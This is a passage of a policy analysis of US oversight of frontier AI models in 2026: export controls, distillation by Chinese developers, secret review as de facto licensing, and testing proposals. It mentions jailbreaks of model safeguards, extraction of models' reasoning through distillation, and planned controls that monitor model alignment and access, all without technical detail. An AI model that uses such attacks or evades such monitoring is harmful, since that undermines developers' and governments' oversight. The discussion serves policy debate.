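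The Logjam attack forced a similar downgrade in Diffie-Hellman, a way for two computers to agree on a secret using a large prime number. The weakness was in the protocol, so browsers without the FREAK bug were also vulnerable. Many servers used the same few 512-bit primes. After about a week of calculation on one prime, researchers could break individual connections that used it in about a minute.

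Both attacks could expose Americans' traffic, 15 years after the government had given up most of the controls. The controls were aimed at foreigners, but they had weakened a standard that Americans also used.

Unlike the old encryption controls, a limit on a hosted model leaves no weakened copies on customers' machines. When Commerce lifted its controls, Anthropic could restore Fable 5 worldwide within a day. The company can also withdraw a hosted model, whereas nobody could recall encryption code once programmers had published it. American controls on frontier models are therefore more effective than the encryption controls ever were, but foreign customers also have more reason to fear them. Foreign users could not run Fable 5 at all in June 2026, while a foreign bank in 1999 could keep using the encryption software it had.

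The comparison with the 1990s works better for flaws that defenders fail to find. If a European software company loses access to a model that would have found a serious bug, the bug may stay in its products for years, including those it sells to Americans. The June outage was too short, and the substitutes too good, for this to have happened on a large scale. A permanent gap between the models available to American and allied defenders would resemble the 1990s more closely.

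### Copying through a model's outputs

Foreign rivals also gain from open access. A Chinese developer cannot download Claude's weights, but it can copy some of the model's abilities through distillation, which means training its own model on Claude's answers. The answers provide a huge number of worked examples that experts would otherwise have to write. This mostly helps with post-training, which refines a model after pretraining.

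Anthropic said in September that it had observed nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude linked to suspected distillation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. It attributed them to Chinese developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. 2,000 accounts, each making 1,000 exchanges a day, would take 100 days to reach 200 million. OpenAI said it had disrupted an attempt to extract its models' protected reasoning and linked part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot. Moonshot has denied that distillation explains Kimi K3's performance and credited changes to the model's architecture.

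The attributions come from companies that compete with those they accuse, but people familiar with the Chinese developers' work have since provided some support. One told Reuters that better safeguards against distillation were part of the reason Z.ai missed its November target for GLM-5.5. If blocking American models' outputs slowed Z.ai down, the company had probably been relying on them.

The risk of distillation is a good reason to control bulk use, but a much weaker reason to keep out all foreigners. Anthropic had already barred Chinese-controlled companies from Claude in 2025, so anyone distilling it for them was evading an existing restriction. Further rules on nationality would mostly affect people who state theirs truthfully. Developers can instead look for groups of accounts that send similar requests, and can make outputs less useful for training. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese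 Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) says that Anthropic stopped users from editing conversation history, which makes it harder to extract the model's reasoning. Ordinary customers in Canada, Germany and Japan could still use Claude while the safeguards that reportedly slowed Z.ai were in place.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expected these safeguards to affect some Chinese laboratories sooner than limits on their access to computing power would. He told VOA in *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that the computing limits would matter greatly for the large pretraining runs behind flagship releases.

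### Washington's choice over Chinese open models

In July the administration considered restricting Chinese models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions the same day science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Fable. Officials also discussed a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with Chinese makers of open models, according to New York Times reporting summarised in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*.

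OpenAI and Anthropic pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals, citing national security. Executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta feared that the two companies would use the issue to lock in their market position, and argued that open models speed up innovation and cyber defence. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce official, thought the dispute was mostly about money and market power. Both sides had a lot to gain, since restrictions would have removed cheap competitors to Claude and ChatGPT, while Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs an open model.

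The administration backed off for now and turned to making American models more competitive. On 4 August White House officials told companies that Chinese open-weight models would not be tested under the new voluntary framework, according to The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. Sean Cairncross, then the National Cyber Director, said the administration was interested in supporting American open-source AI. By mid-October Commerce had put no Chinese developer on its trade blacklist over distillation, Zhou reported.

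Officials had a practical reason to hold back from restricting Chinese models. Even if restrictions had kept those models off American clouds, foreign companies could still have run the copies they had downloaded. If the US government wants those companies to choose American products, it has to offer ones they prefer and can rely on keeping.

President Trump set up a programme in July 2025 to promote exports of American AI to allies. It offers companies that export packages of the technology faster export licences and priority for federal credit, according to an Axios report relayed by 凤凰网科技's *美国AI战略的悖论* (2026). Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, told Axios that the June order showed policymakers no longer valued the strategy behind the programme. The decisions in July and August suggest they still did, but the promotion of American AI is less convincing while Commerce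 reserves the right to reimpose its controls on Fable 5.

Since 19 November, a Commerce Department rule has also restricted Chinese-headquartered companies' use of large amounts of advanced computing in certain overseas data centres. VOA reported that some operators already providing such services must get permission by 17 February 2027 to continue. A person with knowledge of Moonshot's operations told Reuters that if the company lost all overseas computing, its major releases could come a year or more apart instead of six months. Foreign customers can keep the Chinese models they already have but may wait longer for new ones.

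## De facto licensing and the proposals to replace it

Officials have called the review of frontier models voluntary since President Trump ordered it in June. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argued that it is voluntary "in name only". The Center wrote that no single step created a licence requirement, but that the steps together amount to one. The administration decides what standard a powerful model has to meet, who gets early access and when the model can be released to the public.

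On this account, the export-control order against Anthropic makes the other steps effective. Two weeks after the order, officials asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. OpenAI had just seen a competitor lose two products, and it agreed. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

Several critics on the right said much the same. Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, wrote that the country had gone from no AI regulation to "CFIUS-but-for-API-access" in about a week, according to thezvi's *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6*. CFIUS is the federal committee that reviews foreign purchases of American companies. Kevin Frazier of the libertarian Cato Institute objected to decisions by "a few actors taking action behind closed doors" in an article that also ran in Homeland Security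 Newswire as *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law*. Protect Democracy called the review a "secret de facto regulatory regime" when it sued to obtain the framework, according to Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*.

### How the system compares with a real licence

Federal law on new medicines shows what a full licensing system looks like. A manufacturer has to apply for approval before selling a drug, and selling it without approval is an offence. The law sets a standard of evidence and a deadline for the decision. A rejected applicant is given reasons and a hearing, and can challenge the decision in court.

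| Feature | Voluntary review | Export-control order of June |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | No. The threshold is classified and the framework unpublished. | No. Commerce set no technical standard. |
| Duty to apply | None in law | Yes, before giving any foreign person access |
| Deadline | Up to 30 days of government access before partners get the model, but no limit on the partner stage | None. The order applied "until further notice". |
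| Reasons | None that the public can see | A stated risk of diversion, without an explanation |
| Appeal | None, though a developer can withdraw | Very limited review by the courts |
| Penalties | None | Civil and criminal |

The duty to apply and the penalties are the only features of a licensing system that are clearly present. Both come from the export-control order, which covered one company's models for 18 days. Most of the missing features would protect applicants, so developers face some of the risks of licensing without its safeguards.

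Whether this amounts to licensing depends on what happens to a developer that releases a model without approval. In June and July the answer seemed fairly clear for models at the level of Mythos, because officials had taken two of them offline and were approving GPT-5.6's customers one by one. The evidence has been weaker since September. OpenAI and Anthropic have released stronger models to the public with no visible hold, although officials may have cleared those launches privately. "De facto licensing" is therefore a fair description of the summer and may still be accurate, but there is no longer enough public evidence to show that it is.

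Many of these critics accept that the government should review powerful models. The Center wrote that the action against Anthropic "may have been legitimate", and that another administration might have done something similar. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, also treats a security review as reasonable. She distinguishes a governance process, which has published thresholds, time limits, clear outcomes and accountability, from discretion, which depends on relationships and often on politics.

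De Mooy points out that export-control rules have long handled secrecy by making public which encryption key lengths or processor speeds triggered a control, while keeping the government's assessment methods classified. For AI, officials could publish a simple threshold based on computing power or a known capability and keep the detailed hacking tests secret. A developer whose model fell below the threshold would know that it could launch. The threshold would sometimes be wrong, since a small model can be unusually good at hacking, but officials could set it low and quickly clear the harmless models that exceeded it.

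Developers need to know what else the framework restricts. In October, Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* whether it prevents them from sharing models with foreign governments. A British official cannot look up the rule to find out why Anthropic did not provide Mythos 5.1 for testing.

### Favouritism and retaliation

The first objection to unwritten discretion is that officials can use it to help friends or punish enemies. The Center described a hypothetical in which the administration secretly names the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election but excludes the Democratic National Committee. A president could also delay one company's model while clearing a model from a competitor in which his family has invested. Officials could require changes to a model's political content before allowing its release. The Center did not claim that any of this had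 happened.

Marcus, in *What Washington must do*, argued that the June order looked arbitrary and perhaps corrupt. It helped OpenAI, whose president, Greg Brockman, is a major Trump donor, and OpenAI's investors, who include Amazon and the brother of Trump's son-in-law Jared Kushner. These connections show who might have gained from the order, but they don't show why officials issued it. Amazon is also a major investor in Anthropic, and two weeks after the order, officials restricted OpenAI's launch. The AI safety researcher Jeffrey Ladish called that restriction "decent evidence" that the government was not just targeting Anthropic, according to thezvi.

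The government treated the two developers alike in June, but that does not rule out favouritism. A federal judge found that the Pentagon had retaliated against Anthropic in the supply-chain dispute, though an appeals court saw no retaliation in a related case. Favouritism could also affect which customers the government clears, and outsiders cannot check this because it has withheld their names.

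A defender of discretion could argue that officials sometimes have intelligence about a company that they cannot disclose, and that a written rule would force them to either reveal it or let the company in. Courts already handle this problem in other national-security cases by reading secret evidence in private. Officials required to record their reasons could still invent them, but an excluded company would be able to challenge those reasons.

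### The advantage of knowing the rules

According to Stan (2026) in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, the groups that asked the White House to publish its framework objected that secrecy entrenches the biggest laboratories. A company that knows what officials will ask for can schedule its tests and tell customers when to expect a model, while a start-up without that information and its investors have to guess.

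The classified threshold is mainly a problem for companies just behind the leaders, because it makes it hard for them to tell how close their models are to being covered. These companies are the leaders' most likely future competitors. Officials can answer that few companies could build a covered model, and most start-ups do lose little by not reading the rules, since their models are far weaker than Mythos and the rules will never apply to them.

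Publishing the framework's structure would remove much of this advantage with little harm to security, but companies that have been through the review several times would still know the officials and their habits. thezvi's *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins* recounts that Neil Chilson, a free-market technology analyst, had already warned in the spring that arbitrary, informal decisions can be worse than formal regulation because they favour insiders.

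### Whether the Amazon case discourages reporting

Fable 5 went offline a day after Amazon's chief executive mentioned a jailbreak to officials. Anyone who finds the next jailbreak knows that reporting it can take a model offline, which may make some people less willing to report it, but not others.

The developer itself has the most to lose from reporting a jailbreak. Suppose it finds a narrow one in a model that earns $50 million a day, and can fix it quietly. If telling the government carries a 5% chance of an outage as long as the 18.5-day one in June, reporting costs the developer an average of about $46 million (5% × 18.5 days × $50 million). Anthropic has promised to tell the government promptly about "significant" jailbreaks, and on these invented figures it would have a strong reason to interpret "significant" narrowly.

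A business partner such as Amazon has a similar problem if it sells the model or has invested in its developer. It can tell the developer and keep its executives from raising the matter with officials. A competitor with no such ties might become more eager to report, since doing so could get a rival's product removed. Officials would then hear more from people with a motive to exaggerate and less from those who know the model best.

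Independent researchers have no sales to protect, and some may welcome the influence. Others may not want a modest finding to shut down a tool that millions of people use. A researcher who distrusts both the developer and the government might publish the technique instead, giving attackers a chance to use it before anyone fixes the flaw.

There is no direct evidence that the case has had this effect. Public testing continued, and FAR.AI reported in July that it had broken two competing models' safeguards. No export-control order is known to have followed, which should reassure other researchers. Anthropic also opened a reporting programme, and the industry's new severity scale might help officials distinguish minor findings from dangerous ones. But none of this shows how many findings people withheld. The case probably discourages developers and their business partners more than it does independent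 researchers.

A law could reduce the problem by protecting people who report in good faith and by stating how serious a jailbreak must be before officials can suspend a model. The AI Incident Reporting Act, one of the bills De Mooy describes, would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional leaders and committees after it receives a report of a serious incident. That would make it harder for officials to act on a report in secret, but it might also make some companies more reluctant to report incidents if the law doesn't protect them.

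### The alternatives

In its response to the June order, Anthropic asked for a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The security professionals made similar demands in their open letter. These standards are useful for judging a system, but they don't specify who would run it, and the main proposals differ a good deal on that point.

| Proposal | Who decides | On what test | How fast | Appeal |
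|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security professionals' open letter, June | Not specified | Scientific evidence, with restrictions no wider than public safety requires | Not specified | Not specified, beyond a democratic process |
| Center for American Progress, August | The president, under limits set by Congress | For Congress to define | Restrictions would be temporary | Courts, and possibly an override by Congress |
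| White House Accord, September | Each company, with a board committee and an auditor it hires | Minimum internal standards | Standards due by 31 January 2027 | None, because no outside body makes a decision |
| Amodei, November | The government, using its own testers or ones it licenses | Unacceptable risk in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and other areas of national security | No time limit given for tests | A "defined administrative process" |
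| Altman and Brockman, November | Developers, under shared standards | Capability thresholds, with proof of adequate safeguards | Not specified | Not specified |

The Center's proposal responds most directly to the events of June. It would subject any federal restriction on a model to disclosure and court review, "regardless of the authority used". This matters because Trump's order on voluntary review already disclaims mandatory licensing, and Commerce avoided that disclaimer by using a different law. If Congress created a careful review process but left export controls unchanged, officials in a hurry could bypass it in the same way.

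To illustrate with invented time limits, such a law might have required Commerce to give written reasons by 15 June for suspending Fable 5 on 12 June, and CAISI to report its test results by 22 June. The suspension would have ended on 26 June unless a judge extended it. Without an extension, customers would have got the model back four or five days earlier than they did. More importantly, Anthropic, its customers and a judge would have had the government's evidence within days, instead of still not having it months later.

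The Center named two recently introduced bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to address some of these issues. A bill that gave officials a clear power to shut down a model but none of the Center's limits could leave developers worse off than they are now, because Commerce's current authority is open to challenge. De Mooy says another bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, relies on transparency requirements, independent audits and security testing.

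### Mandatory testing

Dario Amodei was already asking for mandatory testing before the export-control order. His *Policy on the AI Exponential*, dated 10 June, described political institutions as slow-moving. According to Just Security's summary, he wanted a qualified third party to test models for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the other three. He also wanted the government to be able to block dangerous deployments. *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (Axios, 2026) reported that these ideas went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering.

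Amodei (2026) made a broader second proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November. It outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and control over the general pace of progress. Developers would have to assess the risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally, and the government could block either step as well as a commercial release. The current review does not cover internal use.

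The speed limit would make a developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*. Even if the rest of the work took no time, that would allow only about four to six such steps a year. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait, which would allow about 26 a year.

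Amodei called his plan an early outline, and it sets no deadline for officials to finish a test. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found a similar weakness in another proposal, which would require CAISI to evaluate every frontier model but give it no power to block one. Developers could release their models if CAISI missed its deadline, so the requirement would be effective only if the agency had the capacity to finish its evaluations on time.

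Suppose each test takes 20 days, CAISI can run two at once, and five developers submit models on the same day. The tests finish on days 20, 40 and 60. If the law lets developers launch after 30 days, three of the five can do so before CAISI has finished testing their models. If the law makes them wait for the tests to finish, the last one waits 60 days because the agency is short of staff. Congress would have to choose between these outcomes or pay for more testers.

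Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI published their own essay the same day. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), it called for shared industry standards that would limit how intelligent AI may become relative to people, and the limits could rise as confidence in safety measures grew. In this account, Altman and Brockman did not ask for compulsory government testing, which OpenAI had called for in June. In September, Altman had welcomed a federal framework with consistent safety requirements but said companies should not wait for legislation, according to The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*.

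OpenAI suggests basing its thresholds partly on perplexity, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text, with lower scores being better. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is on average as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. Developers can measure it during pretraining, before a model has learned to use tools, so it is a plausible early warning. But it is a poor measure of particular dangers, since later training can make a model much better at hacking without improving its predictions of ordinary text. Perplexity would be more useful for deciding when to slow development than for deciding who may use a finished model.

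### Protection for incumbents

Opponents have long suspected Anthropic of promoting regulation to hold back competitors. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, accused the company of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, thought the fears of Anthropic's leaders were genuine. In August 2026, Sacks said Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", referring to the state offices that issue driving licences. Kahn (2026) replied that many industries thrive despite safety regulation.

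Sacks's comparison also reflects poorly on the current system, because learner drivers, unlike AI developers, can look up what their test covers and find out why they failed.

Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a conservative commentary, claimed that mandatory audits would hand control of the industry to evaluators with financial or personal ties to Anthropic. It also pointed to the company's recent stock market listing at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. A law could address some of these concerns by barring evaluators from testing companies that fund them. The Institute for Security and Technology suggested that, because there are only about five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than creating a private industry of assessors.

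The cost of testing is a weaker reason to expect that the tests would protect incumbents. A company that can afford to train a frontier model can probably afford to have it tested, and a law could exempt everyone else. Open-weight developers would find the tests harder to pass, because users can remove the safeguards from a published model and testers would have to judge what it can do without them. The maker of a hosted model can pass a test by adding a classifier. Anthropic, which sells hosted models, would gain if its open-weight competitors failed more often.

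Amodei wants testing for all capable models, open or closed, but denies ever advocating a ban on open weights. Quartz (2026) reported that he calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". Testing open models strictly makes sense for security because nobody can recall them. Mandatory testing could therefore both make the public safer and benefit Anthropic. Congress could limit the benefit to Anthropic by publishing the standard and applying it only to dangers that a model adds beyond what is already available.

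Other critics think Amodei's plan is too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Amodei regards his five elements as a minimum and opposes a federal law that would broadly override state rules, according to thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. His opposition counts somewhat against the charge of regulatory capture, because an incumbent that wanted only one set of rules written in its favour would be more likely to support such an override.

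### The White House Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The administration has so far preferred self-regulation. On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight. On 3 December members of the administration's AI task force met representatives of SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to set dates, according to CNA (2026).

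| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for controls that monitor alignment and keep models from accessing systems in unexpected ways |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

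These deadlines are short, and outsiders can check whether they are met. But the auditors are due a month before the standards they will presumably audit against. Each company hires its own auditor, as companies do for their financial accounts, but the law sets accounting rules and penalises false statements, and the Accord has no comparable legal backing. Microsoft and Amazon, which both develop AI models, have not signed.

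The Accord's controls concern what a model might do on its own, whereas officials ordered Fable 5 offline in June because of what a user might get it to do. A company could therefore meet every milestone and still not know whether the government would object to its next launch.

Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force on 4 October, days after meeting the companies' leaders (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). He chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it. The Force's pending report would help developers most if it stated which official can restrict a model, on what evidence and for how long. The administration could adopt such rules without waiting for Congress, though a later president could drop them just as easily.

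### What the midterm elections can change

The midterm elections on 3 November determined who will control the House and Senate from January. Bills that the current Congress has not passed by then, including the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

A new majority in either chamber could change oversight quickly. Several senators have already written to the administration asking about the framework, and the Center urged the next Congress to hold hearings if this one would not. Committee chairs can call officials to testify and subpoena the document without the president's agreement. Passing a new law is much harder, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and then either Trump's signature or two-thirds of both chambers to override his veto. The election is therefore more likely to make the existing rules public than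 to replace them with a statute, unless Trump decides he wants one.
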